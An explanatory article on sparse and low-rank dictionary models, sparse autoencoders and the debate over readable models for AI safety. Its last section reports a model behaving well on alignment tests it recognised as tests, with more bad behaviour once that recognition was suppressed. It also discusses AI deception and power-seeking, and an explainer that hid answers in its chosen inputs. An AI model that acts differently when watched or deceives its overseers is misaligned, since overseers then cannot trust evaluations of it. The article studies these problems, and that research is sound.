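# Sparse and low-rank dictionary models as interpretable alternatives to neural networks

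## How sparse and low-rank dictionary models work

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing data as sums of a few reusable parts. A computer represents an image patch, a second of audio or the internal state of a neural network as a list of numbers, called a vector. A dictionary is a set of vectors of that same length, called atoms, learned from many examples. The method approximates each example by adding up a few atoms, each multiplied by some amount. The list of amounts for one example is its sparse code, "sparse" because nearly all the amounts are zero. Low-rank factorisation, a related family of methods, also writes data as sums of learned parts, but uses only a small number of parts for the whole data set. Both attract people who want to understand machine-learning models, because a person can look at a handful of parts, perhaps name them, and see which ones went into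 a given result.

Engineers long used dictionaries designed by hand, such as wavelets, which are short waves confined to one place and one scale. Learning the dictionary from data goes back to Olshausen and Field. Their 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted 192 atoms to patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings. The vast majority of the atoms became small, tilted, edge-like patterns, much like those that drive certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Edges were not built into the procedure, which rewarded only accurate reconstruction and a small number of active atoms. A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) took up overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the data have dimensions. The technique then spread to image restoration and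 object recognition, and in 2023 researchers applied it to the internals of language models.

### The objective

Write x for a data vector of m numbers. The dictionary D is a matrix with m rows and p columns, and its columns d₁, …, dₚ are the atoms. The code z is a list of p weights. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ.

For image work, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, give as typical sizes m = 100 (patches of 10 × 10 pixels), p = 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes usually rebuild x exactly, so the method needs a rule for preferring one. The usual rule is to minimise

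½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term adds up the squared differences between the data and the reconstruction; the ½ only cancels a 2 in the derivative. The second term, ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |zₚ|, is the L1 norm of the code. The user sets λ, a positive number that determines how much reconstruction error to accept for a smaller code. When the dictionary is also learned, the atoms must have a maximum length, usually 1. Otherwise, longer atoms with smaller weights could shrink the penalty toward zero without changing the reconstruction.

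Ideally, one would limit the number of nonzero weights directly. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and Mairal and colleagues put the practical limit for exact answers at around 30 variables. The L1 norm replaces the count because it makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and it still produces exact zeros.

The L1 penalty can make a weight exactly zero. If β is the value that best fits the data without a penalty, the penalised weight is the z that minimises ½(β − z)² + λ|z|. The penalty pulls z towards zero with the same force λ however small z is, so the weight is zero if |β| is below λ, and otherwise it is β moved towards zero by λ. This operation is called soft-thresholding, S(β; λ) = sign(β) · max(|β| − λ, 0). The pull of a squared penalty, (λ/2)z², fades as z shrinks, so the weight is β/(1 + λ), which is never zero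 unless β is. The L1 norm is still only a substitute for counting nonzero weights, and when atoms overlap, raising λ occasionally gives a code with more of them.

### A worked example

Take three atoms in two dimensions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and the input x = (1.2, 1.6). The first two atoms rebuild the input with weights 1.2 and 1.6. The third atom rebuilds it alone with weight 2. Using all three is possible too. With λ = 0.1 the costs are:

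| Code (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Half squared error | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (1.1, 1.5, 0) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 1.9) | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.195 |

The last row is the optimum, which we can check using a condition that Mairal and colleagues prove. The inner product of the leftover x − Dz with each atom must equal λ if the atom has a positive weight, and its absolute value must not exceed λ if the atom is unused. Here the leftover is (0.06, 0.08) and the inner products are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the code meets the condition.

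Two things in this small case matter later for anyone reading codes. The penalty shrinks: the input contains exactly 2 units of the third atom and the code reports 1.9. And a zero weight does not mean that the input has nothing in common with an atom. The inner product of x with d₂ is 1.6, which is large, yet z₂ is zero because d₃ already accounts for that part of the input. (Among the codes that rebuild x exactly, the one with the smallest sum of squares is (0.6, 0.8, 1), so a squared penalty would have spread the weight over all three atoms.)

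Nobody solves larger problems by comparing rows in a table. A standard method is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, which Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved to converge. One step is

z ← S(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L; λ/L).

The expression Dᵀ(x − Dz) lists the inner product of each atom with the current leftover. Each weight changes in proportion to its atom's inner product, and soft-thresholding then pulls every weight towards zero. The constant L, at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, keeps the step from overshooting. In the example, L = 2. Starting from all zeros, the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2; halving them and subtracting 0.05 gives the code (0.55, 0.75, 0.95). The next step gives (0.54, 0.745, 0.96). The first two weights keep shrinking as the third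 grows, and it takes nearly a hundred steps before both are exactly zero. This slowness is one reason researchers have built neural networks whose layers are a fixed number of ISTA steps with some quantities learned.

Greedy methods are an alternative that needs less computation. Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder until it reaches a set number of atoms. On this input it picks d₃ with weight 2 and finishes in one step. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a refinement, refits all the chosen weights each time it adds an atom.

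### Learning the dictionary

The atoms, treated as given so far, can be learned by minimising the same objective over D and the codes of all training examples together. This joint problem is not convex, but fixing the dictionary leaves the coding problem just described, and fixing the codes leaves a least-squares problem for the dictionary. Nearly every classical method therefore alternates between the two. Olshausen and Field solved for the codes and then took a small gradient step on the atoms to reduce the error, over about 400,000 image presentations.

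The best-known algorithm of this kind is K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006). It replaces the L1 penalty with a hard limit of T nonzero weights per code.

1. Fix the dictionary and compute a code for every training example, for instance with orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. Take one atom, dₖ, and set aside all examples whose codes do not use it.
3. For the examples that remain, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms. The result is a matrix of leftovers that dₖ alone has to explain.
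4. Find the single direction, with one weight per example, that best approximates this matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of breaking a matrix into ranked components, supplies it directly. The direction becomes the new dₖ and the weights replace the old ones.
5. Do the same for the next atom, using the codes as just updated. After the last atom, go back to step 1.

Suppose two examples use an atom, and their leftovers are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both lie along (0.6, 0.8), so that vector becomes the atom, with weights 5 and 10. Step 2 keeps the codes sparse, because a decomposition over all examples would give nearly every one a small nonzero weight on the atom.

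With one atom per example and a weight fixed at 1, the procedure reduces to k-means clustering, in which each example belongs to one cluster and each atom is its cluster's average. K-SVD in effect lets an example belong to several clusters, to different degrees. Like k-means, it can get stuck short of the best solution. If step 1 were exact, the error would never rise from one round to the next and the procedure would settle in a local minimum. Because step 1 is only approximate, there is no general guarantee of this, though Aharon and colleagues saw convergence in all their experiments. They also recommend replacing any atom that few examples use, and one of any two atoms that are nearly parallel, with the worst-represented example.

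Their first test used 1,500 vectors in 20 dimensions, each a random mixture of three atoms from a known dictionary of 50, with varying noise. K-SVD recovered more of these atoms than a Bayesian method did, although the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and more iterations. They then learned 441 atoms from 11,000 patches of face photographs, each 8 × 8 pixels, allowing at most ten atoms per patch, and used the dictionary to fill in missing pixels. Good results on such tests don't prove that the learned dictionary is the only correct one, because the data determine a unique dictionary only under certain conditions.

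Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) report in *DB-KSVD* that earlier K-SVD implementations had reached hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of examples. They scaled the algorithm to thousands of dimensions and millions of examples by computing the inner products between atoms once in advance and updating atoms in parallel batches. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the work, learning a dictionary of language-model activations took eight minutes, compared with an extrapolated 30 days or more for a naive version.

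### The low-rank family

Let X be a matrix whose n columns are data vectors of length m. A low-rank factorisation writes X ≈ DZ, where D has only k columns and k is well below both m and n. Dictionary learning uses the same formula but different constraints, which change what the parts look like. Low-rank factorisation also works on the weight matrix of a neural network, where it replaces one large matrix with two thin ones.

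Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest member of the family. It subtracts the average and finds the k mutually perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, again through the singular value decomposition. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) point out in *Decomposing Activations into Features* that the components are nested, so adding one leaves the earlier ones unchanged and a wrong guess about k does little harm. However, the components can be hard to interpret. On image patches, they are waves that cover the whole patch. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from images whose content they had scrambled while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency, and Mairal and colleagues got the same waves from a hand-drawn tiger. The components summarise the data efficiently but reveal almost nothing about what is in the images.

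Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of D and Z to be zero or positive, so each part is either absent or added to the others, and parts never cancel. NMF finds parts that people can interpret in images of faces, but Mairal and colleagues report that it finds no such parts in raw patches of natural images. Unlike principal components, the parts can all change when k increases by one. Hänni and colleagues describe an application of NMF to a chess-playing AlphaZero network. Researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, for 10,000 positions. Each position gave one vector of 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, or 640,000 vectors in total. The researchers factorised these into 36 components, a number they chose after trying a range of values. One component tracked the opponent's developed diagonal moves.

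Robust PCA combines the two families. Ordinary PCA is fragile, since one grossly wrong entry in the data can throw the estimate arbitrarily far off. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, instead split the data matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S by minimising

‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of L. It is used in place of the rank, just as the L1 norm is used in place of the count of nonzero entries. If the columns of M are frames of a surveillance video, L contains the still background and S contains the people walking through. For square matrices of side n, Candès and colleagues proved that setting λ = 1/√n recovers both parts exactly with high probability, even when a constant fraction of the entries is corrupt. The proof requires that the rank is not too high, the corrupt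 entries are in random places and the low-rank part is spread out. The last condition is unavoidable because a matrix with a single 1 in one corner is both sparse and low-rank, so there is no way to determine which part it belongs to.

Low-rank methods assume that a few components describe all the data. Every data vector lies near one shared k-dimensional space, and most components contribute to most inputs. Sparse dictionary models assume many atoms, only a few of which are active at once, so each input has its own small space. For example, the 441 atoms in the face dictionary can form about 7 × 10¹⁹ different sets of ten. This flexibility suits data in which many different things can occur, each rarely. It also makes the dictionary far harder to determine, because the atoms used for each example are unknown too. Hänni and colleagues leave open which assumption fits the activations of neural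 networks. They suggest experiments to decide, such as retraining the weights on either side of a layer and checking which method finds the same directions again.

### Classifying with codes

A dictionary describes data, and to make predictions, one adds a classifier that takes the code as its input. The simplest is a linear classifier, which gives each class a score w₁z₁ + … + wₚzₚ. Because the code has few nonzero entries, only a few atoms contribute to the score, so its explanation is short. If the class weights for the three atoms of the worked example were 0.5, −1 and 2, the input (1.2, 1.6) with its code (0, 0, 1.9) would score 3.8, all of it from the third atom.

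Mairal and colleagues distinguish two ways of training such a system. The simpler way is to learn the dictionary first, without labels, and then the classifier. The other is to learn both together, so that the atoms become useful for the task. Joint training is harder because the code is the solution of an optimisation problem, and training requires knowing how that solution changes when an atom changes. Adding a small squared penalty to the L1 term makes the required gradient available when training data are plentiful. The method then resembles backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing error signals back through the layers.

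A multilayer network computes h₁ = σ(W₁x), then h₂ = σ(W₂h₁) and so on, where each W is a weight matrix and σ is a simple nonlinear function, and takes its answer from the last layer. The intermediate values need not be sparse or reconstruct the input, and a direction in the fifth layer has no obvious picture. In a dictionary model, each atom lies in the same space as the data, so an atom for image patches is itself an image patch that can be printed. The model computes its answer from the code with a single weighted sum.

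The step from input to code is harder to interpret because it is nonlinear and depends on all the atoms jointly, as the zero weight on d₂ showed. Joint training brings these models still closer to neural networks, since fitting atoms to a prediction task does less to make them resemble anything recognisable. Stacking dictionaries also narrows the difference. In Castrodad and Sapiro's system for recognising actions in video, described in the monograph, the pooled codes from one set of dictionaries are the input to a second set, whose atoms therefore describe patterns of codes instead of patches of video.

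### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary models are linked to large neural networks by the hypothesis that these networks store information in superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than the network has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French", and researchers usually assume that a network represents it as a direction in its activations. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional features have to overlap.

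Features can share dimensions with little error if they are rarely active together. For example, two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, can share a single number h = f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is. Reading the features from the sign of h fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, this readout still recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance, while no linear readout recovers more than half. Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, along directions 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active with strength 1, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. When all three are equally active, their contributions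 add up to zero.

Individual neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues caution that this is not enough to show superposition, though people cite it as a sign, because two features on perpendicular directions also produce such neurons if the directions don't line up with the neurons. Their formal definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error.

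If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large set, then finding the directions is dictionary learning with activations as the data. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer wider than its input. For an activation vector a it computes

z = ReLU(Wa + b), and then â = Dz,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D together by gradient descent to make ‖a − â‖² + α‖z‖₁ small on average, with α in the role of λ. The columns of D are the atoms. Papers in this field often call them "latents" or "features". Some versions drop the L1 term and keep only the k largest weights.

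A sparse autoencoder differs from classical methods such as ISTA and matching pursuit in that it computes the code in one pass instead of searching for a code for each input. In the worked example, this would fail if W simply held the atoms. The second unit would receive 1.6 both from the input (1.2, 1.6), where it should output 0, and from the input (0, 1.6), where it should be active, so no threshold could separate the two cases. Encoder weights of (−4/3, 1) for that unit do separate them, giving 0 and 1.6. A trained encoder can learn such corrections, but with thousands of overlapping atoms, the same fixed corrections have to work for every combination of atoms.

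According to the Stanford AI Lab post, Bricken and colleagues, who popularised sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, gave two reasons for accepting an encoder that needs less compute. Sparse autoencoders scale easily to very large data sets, and a stronger algorithm might extract features that are present in the activations but that the network itself could never use, because it does no elaborate search. The first reason is weaker now that Valentin and colleagues have run their fast K-SVD on activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and got results competitive with sparse autoencoders on six measures of a standard benchmark. They conclude that sparse autoencoders find strong solutions to the dictionary problem, and the similar results from two such different procedures are good evidence for this. The second concern remains, because both methods could be solving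 the stated problem well while the network computes with something else.

### Two uses of a dictionary

Dictionaries have two roles in readable AI. In the first, the dictionary is the model. In the classifier on codes, for example, every prediction passes through the atoms and there is no other network behind them, so the system is interpretable by design to the extent that people can read its atoms. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), takes a more ambitious approach. It starts from PCA and dictionary learning and treats the layers of deep networks as successive steps of an optimisation algorithm, in order to design new networks on that basis.

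In the second role, the dictionary is a post hoc explanation of an existing network. Researchers freeze the network, run text or images through it, record the activations at some layer and fit a dictionary to them. Fitting the dictionary does not change the network's outputs. The factorisation of AlphaZero's activations used this approach, as does almost all work with sparse autoencoders. *Dictionary learning and SAE*, a set of lecture slides by Zhong (2026), describes the sparse autoencoder as an interpretability technique and "NOT training technique".

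When the dictionary is the model, atoms that miss something important lower its accuracy, which ordinary testing reveals. A poor dictionary that only explains a network doesn't affect the network's performance, so the explanation has to be tested separately. Researchers can replace the real activation with the reconstruction â and check whether the network still behaves as before, or change a single atom's weight and check whether the output changes as expected from the atom's label. Shi and colleagues rank such tests by the strength of the claim they support. Reading a feature off the activations ranks near the bottom, and an explanation that correctly predicts the network's behavior in cases it wasn't fitted to ranks at the top.

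## The argument for readable models and its use in AI safety

The best-known case for replacing opaque models instead of explaining them is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. It concerns models that courts, hospitals and lenders use to make decisions about people. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that explanations of black boxes often misrepresent how they work, and that many applications don't need a black box. She does not discuss dictionary learning, but her first claim is relevant to dictionaries that explain a network, and her second to dictionaries that replace one.

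### Explanations that misstate the model

Rudin uses "explaining" a black box to mean fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary, so anyone who still needs both has an explanation that is wrong somewhere. If the two models agree on 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong about one case in ten, and the user usually doesn't know which.

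A simple model can also match another model's outputs while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A linear model could therefore give race a weight that it does not have in COMPAS.

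Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output but doesn't show how the network uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

A dictionary fitted to a network's activations is open to the same objections. Its reconstruction differs from the real activation, and even a close reconstruction might use parts that play no role in the network. But Rudin's argument works only against approximate explanations. Ten linear layers in a row compute exactly what one matrix computes, so a faithful description can be far shorter than the thing it describes. (Rudin would say that such a model was interpretable all along.)

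### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's second claim rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that for many data sets, many different models predict about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models in some class whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

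*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The task is to predict from 23 features whether a borrower will default. Seven kinds of model scored between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent, and scores varied by around two percentage points across test sets. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2 per cent, and the highest-scoring model was an interpretable one that adds up risk scores in two layers. An algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with only seven leaves that scored about 72 per cent. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, because the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do as well as a black box.

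COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules predicted arrests about as accurately on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

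Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave a mathematical reason to expect such results in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Suppose that every complex model lies within some distance δ of a simple one, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Then every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of the ball's centre. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so a Rashomon set with room for four separate balls contains at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best model.

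This argument for the existence of simple models depends on the supposition being true. Rudin and colleagues defend the supposition for decision trees, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well. It is much less obvious for image or language networks.

The proof also needs a large Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a 2023 paper by Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues, explains how noise leads to one. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample, and complex models overfit. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

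Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of noisy data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records, credit histories and medical measurements. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) separates noisy problems, where the same input can have different outcomes, from problems with a fixed answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. She writes that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. But predicting the next word is noisy by her own definition, because the same text can continue in several ways. Large networks still dominate language, which suggests that noise alone does not ensure that a simple model can match a complex one.

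Her 2018 evidence on images was a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. But its designers had added the readable layer to the end of an ordinary deep network, which still computed the similarities.

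Another advantage of Rudin's simple models over dictionaries is that their features have a meaning before training starts. Her scoring systems minimise prediction error plus λ times the number of nonzero coefficients, which is close to the sparse coding objective, but the coefficients apply to columns such as "age" and "prior arrests". People have to work out what a dictionary atom means after training, if it means anything. Rudin notes that sparsity over pixels makes no sense. Dictionary learning offers sparsity over atoms instead, but its advocates need to show that these atoms are meaningful.

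The Rashomon effect is also a problem for readable models. In the FICO data, scrambling the external risk estimate feature raised the loss of boosted trees by 18 per cent and that of the additive model by 1 per cent. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 per cent and did not affect that of the additive model. Reading one of these models shows how it works but may teach the reader little about borrowers. If many dictionaries fit the same activations equally well, the atoms of any one may likewise reveal little about the network.

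### The argument for AI safety

Rudin is concerned with mistakes that a judge or doctor could catch if they could see how the model worked. People who work on AI safety also worry about general-purpose models that mislead their testers. Their argument for readable models has four premises:

1. Testing a model's behaviour cannot rule out some dangerous failures.
2. An overseer who can read a model's parts can find such failures.
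3. Sparse or low-rank parts are readable.
4. Models made of such parts can do the work of the networks now in use, or such parts can explain those networks faithfully.

The last two have to hold for the same system. A small image classifier with readable atoms would not help anyone oversee an opaque language model.

A label alone is weak evidence that an atom is readable, because it is easy to think of one after looking at the atom's strongest examples. A better test is whether someone who knows the label can predict which new inputs will activate the atom, or how the output will change if the atom's weight changes. These predictions should be more accurate than the same predictions made for random directions. It also matters whether a second training run produces the same atoms.

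For models that are interpretable by design, testing the fourth premise requires comparing their accuracy and computing requirements with those of ordinary networks, on images and language rather than tables. For explanations, it requires measuring how much of the network's behaviour remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Such tests need controls, because a method can appear to work for the wrong reason. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, found grammatical properties in untrained language models as readily as in trained ones.

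Good average results would still not be enough for safety, because a dictionary can account for nearly all of a model's behaviour on ordinary text and miss the rare computation that an overseer is looking for. Rudin's point about the unknown one case in ten applies here too, with the added difficulty that we can't assume dangerous behaviour is spread evenly over the cases.

### What "interpretable" means

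Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that researchers call models interpretable without fixing what the word means. He distinguishes three forms of transparency from post hoc explanation. Applied to dictionary methods, they give different answers:

| Form of transparency | What it requires | Classifier on sparse codes | Sparse autoencoder for a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
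| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | Only the final weighted sum, if few atoms are active | No |
| Decomposability | Each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning | Only if people can name the atoms | Same condition, and the network itself remains opaque |
| Algorithmic transparency | One can prove what training will converge to | For the code with a fixed dictionary, but generally not for the learned dictionary | No |

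Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A linear model with very many inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Dictionary codes have the same weakness, since the weight on one atom depends on which other atoms are available.

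A large model can still give short explanations of single predictions. Lipton notes that a decision tree may have a huge number of nodes while each prediction follows one short path, and Rudin makes a similar point about logical models. Likewise, a face dictionary with 441 atoms uses at most ten of them for each patch. These short explanations help someone who wants to know why a model made one decision, but they don't help an auditor who wants to know whether the model could ever do something dangerous, because the auditor has to consider all the atoms and their combinations.

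Advocates can also accept the objection and state which meaning they intend. Rudin agrees that no definition suits every purpose. Researchers are still debating a general definition a decade after Lipton's paper. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes one based on four mathematical symmetries. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues would instead judge interpretability work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. That standard suits the safety argument, in which a part of a model is readable enough if reading it helps an overseer find a failure.

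### Doubts about both uses of a dictionary

Madsen and colleagues criticise both post hoc explanations and models designed to be interpretable. Designers usually make only part of a model readable. Attention, for example, takes a weighted average of internal vectors, and researchers read its weights as the importance of each word. In older language models, however, an opaque recurrent network had already mixed information from different words into those vectors, so a large weight on one vector didn't show that the corresponding word mattered. The same criticism applies to Rudin's bird classifier and to any dictionary placed on top of a deep network.

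Madsen and colleagues see a cycle in post hoc work in which researchers propose a method, others adopt it, and later studies show that its explanations are unfaithful. Methods for ranking the importance of inputs disagree with one another, even though each is supposed to be faithful. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, starts from the same disagreement and calls for neural networks that are interpretable by design. Madsen and colleagues think that this approach also has a record of failure.

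They suggest three other directions. Developers could train a model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful to it, or so that anyone can easily measure how faithful an explanation is. The model could also explain itself in words, although they see little evidence so far that such explanations reflect its actual reasoning. The first approach has already gone wrong. When researchers trained an explainer together with a predictor, the explainer often learned to encode the answer in its choice of which inputs to show.

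Supporters of dictionaries can reply that Madsen and colleagues ask for measurable faithfulness, and that researchers can already measure it by swapping in the reconstruction or changing an atom's weight. If every prediction must pass through the code, the weighted sum after it is readable by construction. The criticism still applies to whatever computes the code. In a sparse autoencoder, that is the learned encoder and all the network layers before it.

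### Would developers use them?

Even when a readable model works, people may choose one that is cheaper or more capable. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies prefer off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, often because they lack the expertise to build anything else. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy people who distrust new methods, since a transparent medical model that wins doctors' trust might lead to worse care. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that there had been some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. Later experiments with sparse language models have measured part of that cost.

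Rudin answers that a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time when the stakes are high. When her team worked on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Readable models helped the team correct the data, which improved predictions much more. She also blames business incentives for the use of black boxes, since a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

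These answers are good for credit scoring and bail but do little for general-purpose AI, because the ban would apply only where a readable model performs equally well, and no readable model matches a frontier language model. Post hoc dictionaries avoid this problem because they preserve the network's capabilities, but Rudin's original complaint about explanations then applies to them.

### Can reading a model reveal deceit?

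In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defends the first two premises. He argues that because developers set the conditions of training but do not design what the network learns, a model could acquire a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. Asking the model would be an unreliable way to find out, just as it would be unreliable to ask people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a medical scan that would have a high probability of revealing deceit, power-seeking and other flaws, and he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thought the matter urgent because he expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027.

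A case from Anthropic supports his view of behavioural tests. According to the DeepMind team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The DeepMind team cautions that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments, but the original score still did not prove that the model behaved well.

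The case is weaker evidence that reading a model's parts is the solution, because the researchers needed access to the model's internals but only a partial understanding of them. They got their direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer expects interpretability to rule out deception. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had once hoped researchers might understand everything important in a network. He had worked out the complete algorithm that a small network used for modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but large models have proved too messy. Certifying that a model is not deceptive would require understanding so much of it that the remainder was too small to contain the deception. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over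 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the known share would be about 3 per cent at most.

Nanda thinks that no method, including behavioural testing, can guarantee that a neural network isn't deceptive, and he wants several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. He especially favours probes, which need little enough computation to run every time someone uses a model. His position is compatible with a weaker second premise, that reading a model's parts improves the chance of finding a failure. But dictionaries would then have to be judged against simpler tools such as probes.

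In 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a broader criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that auditing models for deception was out of reach, that interpretability had shown little power to predict anything in advance, and that it might even speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. In a public debate with the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, recorded in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he added that deception might be spread so thinly through a network that no single part is deceptive, in which case even a complete catalogue of parts would not reveal it. He also cited a well-known study of how the language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with either "John" or "Mary". The circuit found for this one small task was already large, and it did not account for all of the model's performance.

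Bushnaq agreed that interpretability was of practically no use at the time, and compared it to quantum mechanics in its early days. He thought researchers were looking at the wrong units. Asking what a neuron means, he said, is like asking whether a transistor in a laptop belongs to the web browser. He was optimistic because neural networks work on data they have never seen, even when they have more parameters than training examples. A function that only stored its examples would fail on new ones, so the network must be doing something with a much shorter description. Segerie objected that a chess program might have memorised many endgames, for which there is no short description. Bushnaq answered that researchers could treat such memories as a database and study the rest separately.

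Bushnaq's argument is a reason to look for units other than neurons, but it does not show that those units are atoms in a sparse sum. A short description can also be unreadable. A compressed file is shorter than the original but harder to read, and a description of GPT-3 one-thousandth the size of its 175 billion parameters would still contain 175 million numbers.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in the comments on Segerie's post that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough beforehand, citing the early history of electricity. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any line of research, and that one has to look at the actual obstacles.

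Some of Segerie's evidence is now out of date. In the debate, he noted that researchers had found only familiar human concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. Nanda described a later study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, although he knew of no other case like it. In a later review of his post, Segerie wrote that he now considered interpretability more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model's internal representations. He still saw large problems and stood by his view of the field's priorities.

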